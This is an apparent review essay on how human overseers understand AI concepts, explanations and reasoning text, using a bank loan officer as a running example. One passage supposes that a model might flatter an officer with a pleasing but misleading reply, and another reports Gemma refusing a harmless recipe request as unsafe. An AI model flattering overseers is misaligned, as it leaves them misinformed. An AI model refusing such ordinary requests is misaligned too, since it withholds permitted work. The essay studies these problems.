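Chess players can be fairly sure that AlphaZero's concepts are worth learning because AlphaZero wins. An overseer can't assume the same of the network's concept, which may be a mistake, such as treating transfers from savings as irregular income. The examples have to show any such mistake.

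Two experiments on railway safety suggest that people often miss such problems. In both, participants rated a simulated AI that had labelled photos of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not. For each photo, participants saw the AI's "concept" as a set of five other images that it supposedly treated as similar. Features the AI relies on should recur in all five images, while features it ignores should vary.

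Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 people to rate from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. The five kinds of concept are given below for a photo of someone walking on the tracks, with ratings averaged over all six types of scene in the experiment.

| What the five images showed | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
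| People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| People in similar clothes, with no tracks | 31.9 |

Participants clearly noticed when the images were no longer connected to the tracks. But they rated the second row lower than the first, and no better than the third, in which the AI had consistently misclassified walking as standing. Müller had expected them to rate the second row as highly as the first, because an AI that groups different activities on the tracks has arguably identified what makes the scene dangerous.

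Participants' descriptions help to explain this. For both the second and third rows, well over 90% mentioned where people were in relation to the tracks, but only a little over a third mentioned what those people were doing. Someone who writes "person on tracks" in both cases has described the AI's generalisation correctly but overlooked its error. One could defend these participants, since standing on a railway track is about as dangerous as walking on one.

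The second experiment in *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) varied whether the five images had the same background as the original photo, a feature that clearly shouldn't matter. A repeated background suggests that the AI relies on the location, so it might fail to recognise danger elsewhere. The 59 participants had watched a video warning that overly similar concept images cast doubt on whether the AI will cope with new scenes.

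Participants still gave almost the same average rating whether the background was repeated (55.0) or varied (53.6), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Forty people rated the two less than five points apart, 14 preferred the repeated background and five preferred the varied one. When the images varied in how far people were from the tracks, the most important feature, participants even gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. They gave the AI credit for matching on some feature, although an AI that ignores distance and relies on location is especially unreliable.

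Müller and Klausing suggest that participants answered an easier question than the one they were asked. They may have judged whether each feature matters for danger, decided that the background doesn't, and ignored it. That is sensible when judging a railway scene, but an overseer judging an AI needs to know what matters *to the system*. It is unclear from the ratings whether participants missed the repetition or noticed it and didn't mind. All the participants were novices, and no real AI was involved. But the flaw was easier to see than it would usually be, because the backgrounds repeated exactly, whereas a real classifier might, for example, produce only images taken in sunny weather.

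So examples can teach an expert to make the same choices as the system, but can leave a novice unable to tell that a concept is defective. The bank could reduce this risk by showing the officer statements that *don't* activate the unit alongside those that do. If two statements differ only in a transfer from savings, the officer can easily see that the network is responding to the transfer.

### Giving the concept a new word

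Examples take time to study, and an overseer who encounters a concept every day needs a way to refer to it. Hewitt and colleagues propose new words, or *neologisms*, for such concepts and show how to add them to a language model.

A language model represents each word or part of a word by an *embedding*, a list of numbers. To add a word $w$, the researchers give it a new embedding $E_w$ and write prompts that use it. Each prompt $x$ comes with a preferred response $y_c$, which shows the intended concept, and a rejected response $y_r$, which doesn't. Training then adjusts only the new embedding:

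$$\min_{E_w} \; \mathbb{E}_D\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

$D$ is the collection of examples, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model comes to favour the preferred responses. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before on prompts that don't contain the word.

They tried three words with versions of Google's open model Gemma:

- **Length.** The word replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of a certain length. Gemma never met the length requirements with the ordinary word, but often did with the new one.
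- **Diversity.** This word asked for a response unlike earlier ones. When guessing a number from 1 to 9, Gemma normally chose 5 or 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right answer. The new word made its guesses much more varied.
- **Quality.** Gemma scored its own responses, and the word learned to stand for the ones it scored highly. Requests for "extremely good" responses in this sense produced an average score of 3.8 out of 5, against 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones.

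The first two words convey human concepts to the machine, which helps people control it but not understand it. Only the quality word conveys a machine concept to people. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good, Gemma refused, saying the recipe might be unsafe. This is informative because refusals were often among the responses Gemma scored lowest. But the researchers learned this by reading the output, and they didn't test whether the word helped anyone else predict what Gemma would score highly.

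A new word would be more useful to an overseer if the model could define it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found that a small Gemma model often can, even though its training includes no definitions. They trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. When asked about the word for wrong answers, the model described responses with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

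Such a description might be invented, so the researchers put it to the test. In what they call *plug-in evaluation*, they replace the new word in a prompt with the model's description of it and measure how much of the intended effect remains:

$$\frac{\text{score with description} - \text{normal score}}{\text{score of training examples} - \text{normal score}}$$

On average, the new words produced 92% of the effect. Longer descriptions, which a second model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, produced 83%, and the best single-word synonyms produced 39%.

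Some synonyms worked even though people would see no connection in meaning. The researchers call these *machine-only synonyms*. For a word that meant "answer in a single sentence", Gemma gave the synonym "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer made its response more flattering.

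These synonyms show that a description can pass plug-in evaluation without helping an overseer understand the concept. "Lack" passes because the model responds to it as intended, but an overseer who read that the new word means "lack" would not know that it produces short answers. Longer descriptions can also mislead people. The one for wrong answers achieved 127% of the effect, more than the training examples themselves. It was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, so someone who read it would probably expect nonsense rather than incorrect answers.

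The researchers could recognise such failures because they had chosen the concepts themselves. With a real machine concept, nobody would know the right definition in advance. Later work has made the words more versatile. For example, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) trains models to use a new word themselves to name a behaviour when they see it. But the paper uses this to control harmful behaviour and doesn't study whether it helps people understand a model.

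### Objections to new words

One objection is that the gap may close without new words, because models get better at using human concepts as they grow. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models still react to meaningless changes in a prompt in ways people can't follow, and that systems with superhuman abilities will widen the gap. Their second point is stronger, because larger models may well acquire more of the concepts that only people have, which shrinks $H - M$, but this does not shrink $M - H$, the concepts that only the model has and that cause trouble for overseers. AlphaZero had many human chess concepts and still found moves that grandmasters called unnatural.

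Others say that existing words are enough, since a long description can convey any new idea. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but argue that it would be too cumbersome. If people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, they would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. This is a good argument for new words for concepts that come up often, but a weak one for a single decision, because the loan officer can understand "uneven incoming payments, including transfers from savings" without learning a word for it. The overseer must also learn a concept in some other way before a new word for it saves any effort.

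A third view is that researchers should map a model's internal mechanisms exactly instead of looking for convenient words. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* hasn't been enough to explain how its nervous system works. They add that an exact map may be at the wrong level of detail for people to use. That is persuasive as a point about communication, but a map can also be used to check whether an explanation is true.

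This matters most if the system itself does the teaching, because an overseer who has learned a concept only from the system has no independent way to notice that the lesson left something out. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) imagine a language-model version of AlphaZero that introduces a concept under a new name, answers questions and sets puzzles suited to what the player already understands. They acknowledge that this approach depends on a cooperative model, and that inspecting a model's internals directly may be better where safety is at stake or the model might be deceptive.

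## Checking understanding during the conversation

In a conversation, overseers can show what they have understood before they act on it. Whether they do depends on what they and the system ask each other, because many ordinary replies are compatible with a misunderstanding.

Suppose the bank's loan officers can question a language model that has access to the scoring formula. An officer asks why the bank refused the applicant, and the model answers that payment rate and number of loans each contributed −9 points. The officer says "Yes, I see," but still thinks the applicant has too few loans. From then on, both treat the point as settled.

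If the model had asked the officer to restate the explanation, the officer might have said that both features lowered the score. That is true, but it is also consistent with the misreading. A better question is what would happen to the score if the applicant took out another loan. The officer says it would rise, which reveals the misreading. The model can then explain that the applicant has five loans, that the average is two, and that each additional loan lowers the score by 3 points. To check the correction, it asks what would happen if the applicant paid off two loans. An answer of "up by 6 points" shows that the officer can use the explanation, which another "I see" would not show.

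### Moves that ground an explanation

These are the main moves, with examples from the same conversation:

| Move | Example | Evidence it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "Yes, I see." | The officer believes they have understood |
| Follow-up | "So how many more loans does the applicant need?" | What the officer is building on, right or wrong |
| Clarifying question | "Does 'negative' mean too low?" | Where the officer is unsure |
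| Restatement | "Both features pulled the score down." | What the officer took from the words, as far as the restatement goes |
| Repair | "No, another loan would lower the score." | The model has noticed a misunderstanding |

The follow-up in the table would reveal the misreading without any test if the model noticed that the question rests on a false belief. Noticing this can be hard. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) analyses an online help chat in which someone took the word "try" to be part of a command they were meant to type. The mistake surfaced seven turns later in an error message, "try command not found". When the researchers asked GPT-4o to explain what had gone wrong, it did not identify the cause.

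As that error message suggests, actions can be better evidence of understanding than words. In *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004), one student, the director, told another, the builder, how to build simple Lego models. Pairs took 90 seconds per model when the director could see the builder's blocks and 194 seconds when a barrier hid them. When the blocks were visible, builders often held one above where they thought it belonged and waited for the director to confirm it. Seeing each other's faces made no significant difference.

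Pairs with hidden blocks compensated by using about twice as many words, and only 5% of their models contained a mistake. Ten other directors recorded instructions for builders to follow later. Those builders could pause and rewind the tape, but they got 39% of the models wrong. A second builder who followed the worst set of instructions did almost as badly as the first, so the instructions were probably at fault. The gap may overstate the value of conversation a little, because the experimenter showed each pair its mistakes after every model, while the directors who made recordings never saw their builders' mistakes.

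The loan officer's draft letter to the applicant is the closest thing they have to a visible workspace. A model that could read the draft would see the advice to take out another loan and could correct it without asking the officer anything.

### How often language models ask

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, measured how often these moves occur in real conversations with language models. They sorted turns into three groups:

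- *Advancing* turns carry the conversation forward. They include acknowledgements and follow-ups.
- *Disambiguating* turns deal with uncertainty, either through a clarifying question or through an *overresponse*, an answer that covers more than the person reasonably asked for.
- *Addressing* turns respond to a failure. The speaker repairs a misunderstanding, rewords an earlier request or starts the conversation again.

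GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and its labels agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on a small sample. Two of the collections, WildChat and Bing Chat, contain conversations with OpenAI models. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person played the assistant.

| | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User's turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant's turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
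| User's follow-ups for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Assistant's turns that overrespond | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues summarise the first column by saying that models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to follow up. The people in that comparison are the models' own users. Human assistants clarified just as rarely as the models did. The models differed more clearly from the human assistants in seldom following up and often answering at length instead. These comparisons are rough, since the human assistants handled narrower tasks, such as making bookings.

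Early failures in a conversation predicted later ones. In WildChat, the chance of an addressing turn was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% right after another addressing turn. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe these failures as compounding, though difficult requests would produce the same pattern even if no failure caused the next one.

They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict trouble before the assistant had answered, by forecasting from the user's message alone what kind of turn the user would take next. It did only somewhat better than chance, scoring 0.61 where guessing gives 0.5. From its most confident correct forecasts, they built a test of 1,740 requests called RIFTS. A model passes an item if it asks a clarifying question, follows up or simply answers, whichever the forecast calls for. Unmodified models averaged 23%,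 below the 33% expected from guessing. The models nearly always answered when an answer was right, but they asked a clarifying question or followed up as required on only about 2% of the other requests.

The proposed remedy uses a forecast to decide whether to instruct the model to clarify or follow up. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on RIFTS to 54%, a large gain. But the method had an advantage, because its forecaster worked the same way as the one used to select the test items. RIFTS also checks only whether the model asked the right kind of question, not whether the question helped anyone.

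Newer models still rarely ask clarifying questions when a request is vague. In November 2026, Zhang, Bao and colleagues took 250 complete requests and removed information from them (*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*). For example, a request to summarize an article into five bullet points, with a stated focus, became "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question in response to at most 11% of these vague requests. The developers of all three have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

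Telling a model to ask more is a crude solution. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, asked a question before and after two attempts to change its behaviour:

| | Vague requests | Complete requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 2% |
| With an instruction to ask | 38–47% | 43% |
| After training | 88–91% | 5% |

With the instruction, the model questioned people about equally often whether or not they had told it everything it needed. The training rewarded questions that uncovered missing information, so the model learned when to ask as well as how. Zhang and colleagues used simulated users who always answered relevant questions, and regard their results as an upper bound for cooperative people.

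Both studies measured whether a model finds out what the user wants. A model that explains itself must also find out what the user has understood, and a high score on either test is no evidence that it will do so.

### A test of common ground

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, February 2026) comes closer, because one party has to get instructions across to the other. It adapts a task from research on human pairs. A helper sees a pattern of four pieces, and a worker has to recreate it from 24 pieces, many of which look alike. The two communicate by text and solve four puzzles after a practice round. The same pieces recur, so a pair can save effort by agreeing on what to call them.

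Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1, half of them as helper and half as worker. In half of the pairs, the helper also received pictures of the worker's progress. The benchmark records:

- whether the finished pattern exactly matches the target
- how many words and turns the pair uses
- how the two refer to the pieces, and whether they come to share the same terms
- how often each of them presents, clarifies, repairs or accepts something

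Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the helper could see the worker's progress, but they didn't improve from one puzzle to the next in either condition. Poelitz and colleagues expected pairs without the pictures to talk more, as human pairs do, because they had to rely on language. Instead, these pairs used about the same number of words and made fewer clarifications and repairs. Clark and Krych's human pairs had used twice as many words and made few mistakes.

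The transcripts suggest why people stopped checking. When one worker asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see their progress and gave the next instruction, though it could have described what the worker should be looking at. Another person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction when the piece came up in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people ask less when their questions make no difference.

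People did adapt to the model by adopting its identification numbers for the pieces, such as "ID16", even though these are hard to remember. GPT-4.1 mostly kept repeating full descriptions when a shorter name would have been enough.

The study tested one model, now old, with ten people in each combination of role and view. No human pairs did the same task by text, so some of the differences from earlier research may come from typing instead of speaking. A newer model, GPT-5.2, labelled the moves, which adds some uncertainty. In *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o agreed with people less than people agreed with each other when labelling whether a speaker had got their meaning across (0.48 against 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement).

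### Silence recorded as agreement

Even a model that is good at establishing mutual understanding during a conversation needs an accurate record of what the other party accepted. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches, and the user either agrees or changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user agreed, but ask the user if they changed the subject.

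Four small models got both versions right in only 3% to 14% of scenarios, although they had the whole conversation history. They were 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to take an action when the user had ignored a proposal for it than when nobody had proposed it. Two complete agent systems with their own memory had a similar problem. Of the ignored proposals they kept, they recorded at least 86% as confirmed information or facts about the user.

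Chen and colleagues added a ledger of who had proposed what, whether the user had accepted it and where it applied, and made the agent check the ledger before acting. With the full history available, DeepSeek's model went from getting 6% of scenarios right to 56%. An explaining system could keep a similar ledger for the loan officer. It would list "loans count against the applicant" only as a statement from the model until the officer answers a question that depends on it.

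### Agentic interpretability

Kim and colleagues, who imagine a chess tutor that teaches players new concepts, call their general proposal *agentic interpretability*. The model proactively helps a person understand it over several turns, keeping track of what they know and where they are confused. It can do this simply through the earlier conversation or in an organised record. The person also builds up an understanding of the model as they learn.

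Kim and colleagues argue that without a picture of its reader's knowledge, a model has to guess what they need or explain everything, and the reader has to keep restating what they don't know. This may work for simple ideas but is inefficient for complex ones. They also value people's understanding for its own sake, not only for fixing particular faults, because they fear that people will otherwise fall further behind the systems they use. They want to start while most models are still cooperative.

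Kim and colleagues admit that the method is hard to evaluate. The person's answers help determine the explanation, so two officers who start with the same question may end up with different explanations, and nobody can rerun one officer's conversation with only one thing changed. They suggest using language models as stand-ins for people during development. That would be cheap, but simulated beginners have tended to know too much. A more convincing test is to ask people to predict the model's behavior, such as whether it would refuse a request, and compare their predictions with what it does.

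Models also often lack access to the causes of their own behavior. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the related criticism that a fluent explanation need not reflect the computation behind the output. Adapting an explanation to the reader doesn't solve this problem and could hide it, because readers easily accept a false account that fits what they already believe.

A model can also use what it knows about a reader to please them instead of informing them. Suppose the bank's model infers that the officer takes negative entries to mean "too low". It can correct the officer, or say that the applicant's credit history is "still thin", which will sound right to the officer and end the conversation sooner. If developers reward the model when officers say they are satisfied, the second reply may well score higher. Kim and colleagues note that a model's picture of its user can affect its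 behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways, but they don't measure how often this leads to flattery. Rewarding the model when officers make correct predictions about the formula would be safer. Someone else should write the questions that test those predictions, because the model could leave out whatever it explained badly.

### When a conversation is worth the cost

Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier work by Dillenbourg and others, who found that people's effort at grounding depends on how likely it is that the other party lacks the information, what it costs to share it and what it costs if they don't. The same factors suggest a rule for overseers. Let $m_w$ be the share of readers who misread a written explanation, $m_c$ the share who still have the misreading after a conversation, $L$ the cost of one misreading and $c$ the extra cost of the conversation. The conversation is worth having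 if

$$(m_w - m_c)\,L > c$$

Suppose 20% of officers misread the two-line display, 5% would still misread it after a conversation, and each misreading creates an hour of work for the bank. The conversation saves 0.15 × 60 = 9 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes 6 extra minutes. If the bank adds "each further loan lowers the score" to the display and only 8% misread it, a conversation saves less than 2 minutes, which no longer justifies the extra 6.

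Written explanations therefore suit questions that come up often, because the bank pays to test and revise a sentence once and every later reader benefits. Clark and Krych point out that professional writers make themselves understood without immediate feedback, apparently because they have learned to revise in ways that prevent misunderstandings. Text also suits an auditor who needs to see exactly what every officer saw. A conversation is better when the case is unusual, the reader's knowledge is uncertain or a mistake would be expensive. But the system must respond to questions and remember corrections, which GPT-4.1 often failed to do in the puzzle task.

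Officers can also use both. In an experiment by Monk that Poelitz and colleagues describe, people solved a design problem by text, with or without a shared written report. The report helped them remember the arguments for their solution but didn't help them remember the solution itself, perhaps because they took care to agree on the solution even without a report but let arguments pass unless someone objected. An overseer who concentrates on whether to approve a decision may also let the reasons for it pass unless they object to one.

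Kim and colleagues recommend that the model end by writing a summary, like meeting minutes, which the person can check and improve. A summary of what the model said would look the same whether or not the officer had understood it, so the bank could add the officer's own answers, such as "another loan would lower the score by 3 points", which a colleague can check against the formula.

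## Reading reasoning text that was not written for the overseer

In a conversation, an overseer can ask the model what it meant. Many overseers also read the model's reasoning text, but the model doesn't write it for them. Writing it makes the model's answers more accurate, because each sentence becomes input for the next. A loan officer who reads the text afterwards to learn why the model recommended a refusal is much like someone overhearing a conversation.

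### Addressees and overhearers

Researchers who study conversation distinguish three kinds of listener. The *addressee* is the person the speaker is talking to. *Side participants* are part of the conversation but aren't being addressed at that moment. *Overhearers* aren't part of it. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) counts people who listen later as overhearers, so the term would also cover someone who reads a transcript. Speakers choose their words for the addressee, who can interrupt if something is unclear. Overhearers have to interpret those same words without being able to interrupt.

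Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, compared how well a speaker's partner and an overhearer understood the same conversation. One person described a set of tangrams, abstract figures made of geometric shapes, and a partner tried to arrange copies in the same order. An overhearer attempted the same task. Overhearers heard every word the partners heard but matched the figures less accurately. Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000) describe overhearers as understanding much less than the people in the conversation.

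An overhearer can miss what a speaker means partly because the speaker moves on once the addressee has understood, whether or not anyone else has. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) reports that different people in one experiment called the same figure "the rice bag", "the whale", "the complacent one" and "the stretched-out stop sign". An addressee who can't see a whale in the figure can say so, but an overhearer has to guess which figure the speaker means.

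An overseer's ability to reread reasoning text may not make up for this. Some of Schober and Clark's overhearers could stop and restart a recording as often as they liked, and it didn't seem to help them.

Reasoning text may be harder to follow than an overheard conversation, because the model has no partner while it writes. In an experiment by Fox Tree (1999), overhearers identified tangrams more accurately from a dialogue than from a monologue. Clark and Bangerter cite several studies in which people gave worse descriptions when they received no feedback. A partner's questions probably lead a speaker to give descriptions that other people can follow too.

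Overhearers also recall significantly less of a conversation after a brief delay than speakers and addressees do, according to *Remembering conversation in group settings*.

Having all the information is still not the same as having been included. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark showed this with 96 students in groups of three. A director described 12 tangrams to one partner over six rounds, then did the task again with a second partner. The second partner had spent the first conversation in one of four positions:

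| Second partner's position during the first conversation | Time for their first round | Director's words per figure | Figures introduced as already familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the director, as a silent side participant | 70 seconds | 15 | 86% |
| In another room, seeing the figures and hearing everything by video | 128 seconds | 23 | 50% |
| In the same room, hearing everything but not seeing the figures | 217 seconds | 46 | 18% |
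| In another room, doing something else | 196 seconds | 30 | 10% |

The last column counts phrases such as "the stair climber", as opposed to "someone that looks like they're trying to climb stairs".

People in the first two rows had seen and heard the same things, and the director knew it, but directors still relied less on shared knowledge with the partner who had watched by video. Hearing the conversation without seeing the figures saved no time compared with missing it.

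These figures measure the pairs' effort, which depends on the director's caution as well as on what the partner knew. Errors were rare (2.3%) and about equally common in all four conditions, because all the second partners could now talk to the director. An overseer who has only the reasoning text can't make up for missing background this way.

An officer who can see the text and everything the model was given is roughly in the position of the partner watching by video. An officer who sees only the text is closer to the partner who couldn't see the figures, and may not know which account the model means by "the second account".

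### Shorthand that outsiders can't follow

People who talk about the same thing repeatedly develop a shorthand. In an experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer that Clark and Bangerter describe, "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" eventually became "the martini". Clark and Bangerter call such a temporary agreement about how to see something a *conceptual pact*. One pair never agreed on how to see a figure, so the person describing it called it "your monk and my machine gun" from then on. Although the words are ordinary, nobody else could have identified the figure from them.

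Reasoning text could cause the same difficulty. Suppose the bank's model writes early on that an applicant's uneven deposits are probably transfers from savings, and calls them "the noise" from then on. An officer who starts reading halfway through may think the bank's data contain errors.

It is unclear how far the comparison with people holds. Krauss and Weinheimer's speakers shortened their descriptions when a partner responded, but not when they spoke into a tape recorder for future listeners. A model has no partner either, but it can use a short name without anyone's agreement because it is the next reader of its own text.

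The officer can usually work out what "the noise" means by finding where it first appears. That won't work if the model learned an unusual sense of a word in training and never introduces that sense. The officer's colleagues could then collect many passages that contain the word, guess its meaning, and replace the word with their guess to see whether the model continues in the same way. As with Hewitt and colleagues' coined words, a guess that passes this test could still mislead people.

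### Which sentences the model relied on

A reader who understands every word still has to work out how the sentences are connected. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They say that one sentence *causally depends* on an earlier one if deleting the earlier sentence changes what the model writes at that point:

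$$M(q, R) \not\approx M(q, R_{-c})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $R$ is all the reasoning text before the later sentence (the target), and $R_{-c}$ is $R$ without the earlier sentence $c$. $M$ is the sentence the model writes next, and $\not\approx$ means that the two results differ in meaning. At least one sentence has to stand between $c$ and the target, because otherwise the model would probably write the deleted sentence again.

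To find these dependencies, the researchers did the following:

1. They had a model solve a problem and split its reasoning text into sentences.
2. They deleted one earlier sentence and kept all the others before the target.
3. They had the model write the target sentence again. It always chose the most probable next word, so that random variation couldn't cause a difference.
4. A second language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were. A score of 2 or less out of 10 counted as a dependency and a score of 8 or more as none. They left out the cases in between. The researchers checked a sample of 200 and found no mistakes.

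In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences it depended on:

- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
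- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious one because it contains the number in the target sentence. When C was deleted, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting B made no such difference, presumably because the model could still get the 60 metres from the question.

The full test had 50 questions like this one. They came from 15 school arithmetic problems, each solved by two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus. Each question had exactly one correct option and showed how the new sentence would begin if that option were missing.

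| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Average participant | 29% |
| Best participant | 48% |
| Most popular answer, all 50 questions | 40% |
| Most popular answer, the 25 questions on which at least half of participants agreed | 40% |

The abstract gives the last figure as 42%, but the results section gives 40%, and only 40% matches a whole number of questions (10 of 25). On the other 15 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same wrong answer. So two loan officers who independently agree about why the model wrote something could easily both be wrong.

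Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and those who took longer over a question were no more likely to get it right. Education, a scientific background and frequent use of AI made no detectable difference. Neither did familiarity with reasoning text, but only 12 participants were unfamiliar with it, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

The average also hides a large difference between the two models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's text but only 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing and suggests that Qwen3's text drew them towards the wrong sentences. However, there were only about 25 questions per model, and a different set might have produced a smaller gap. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between questions, a practice in psychology that Clark criticised in a 1973 paper, *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect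 Fallacy*.

### What deleting a sentence can show

A wrong answer on this test doesn't always mean that the reader misunderstood the reasoning. In one problem, a model calculating 25% of 16 wrote "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", and participants correctly identified the sentence this depended on, "Let me calculate 25% of 16". Without that sentence, the model began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25" instead. Both calculations give 4, so the deletion changed the model's method, but there is no sign that it changed the result. Levy and colleagues compared only the next sentence, so they can't say how often a deletion would have changed the final answer.

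The method can also miss information that the model used if that information appears more than once. Another problem gives Seattle 20 sheep and Charleston four times as many. The target sentence calculates Charleston's total as 4 multiplied by 20. At least half of the participants said that it depended on an earlier sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep. This counted as wrong only because the model had repeated that fact just before the target, so removing the earlier sentence still left a copy. These participants had arguably found a fact that the model needed.

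Easy problems make this more likely. The models solved all 15 problems, and the facts they needed were in the question, so many sentences could be deleted without consequence. On a harder problem, a model may need an intermediate result that appears only once in its reasoning text. Deleting the sentence that contains it would matter more, and readers might see the dependency more easily. Levy and colleagues expect their findings to hold in other domains, but they haven't tested this.

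Always choosing the most probable word causes another difficulty. If the model is almost equally likely to continue in two ways, deleting a barely relevant sentence can change which one it chooses. Some of the "correct" answers may therefore be sentences that had very little influence. A large influence would also go unnoticed if it didn't change the most probable words.

The experiment also didn't include text written by people for comparison. Participants might do just as badly at predicting how deleting a sentence would change what a human author wrote next. Levy and colleagues conclude that the models use language in a fundamentally different way from people. Their results are consistent with that, but don't show that the difficulty is specific to AI.

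Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust the common practice of picking out a sentence in these texts and saying that it led the model to its next step. In another problem, a model worked out the price of 16 glasses, some of them discounted, and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" That question depended on the model's first sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model didn't stop to check at that point and began to state the total. Most people would take the question to mean that something in the calculation looked doubtful, and the sentence most often picked as its cause was the one that worked out the discounted price.

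Readers can misread even familiar phrases this way. In human speech, "wait" often signals doubt, and "let me break this down" does little more than fill time. In these examples, a filler phrase affected what the model did next, and an apparent expression of doubt depended on a filler phrase. Whether reasoning text is a faithful explanation is a separate question, but a reader can make this mistake even when every calculation in the text is correct.

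Levy and colleagues recommend investigating reasoning text rather than accepting it as an explanation. The bank can do this by changing something and running the model again. Suppose the text includes "The applicant has five loans", and an officer wants to know whether the number of loans affected the recommendation. The officer should change the number to two on the application form and have the model write new reasoning text from the beginning. Deleting the sentence from the reasoning text isn't enough, because the form also lists five loans. If the recommendation changes consistently when the officer repeats the comparison several times, the number of loans mattered. If it doesn't, the number may still have counted against the applicant without being decisive, so the officer should also test cases closer to the borderline.

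## Testing whether the overseer has understood

Changing an applicant's number of loans and running the bank's model again shows whether the loans affected its recommendation, but not what the loan officer believes about them. Researchers often ask officers whether they understand the explanation, which is the easiest test but an unreliable one, because people are poor judges of their own understanding.

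### Why self-report fails

People tend to think they understand how things work better than they do, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their understanding of facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that one reason may be that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A loan officer who uses the bank's display every day could easily make the same mistake.

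Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people reading AI explanations. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with an AI's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Colours showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the estimate, and participants could load more requests or invent their own. Forty people took part with a moderator watching by video, and 107 did so online without one. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage:

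| Stage just completed | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the estimates without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the AI's output in eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing which predictions were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the moderated group got 2.85 of the eight predictions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Those scores alone don't prove that people had overrated themselves, because a rating of 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features, and most of the questions required more than that to place a borrower's risk within a 20-point band. People also lowered their own ratings on the same scale, which is better evidence, though some of the final drop may be a reaction to a disappointing score.

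People lowered their ratings only after they saw the results of their predictions. If the bank tests its officers, it should therefore tell them which answers they got wrong.

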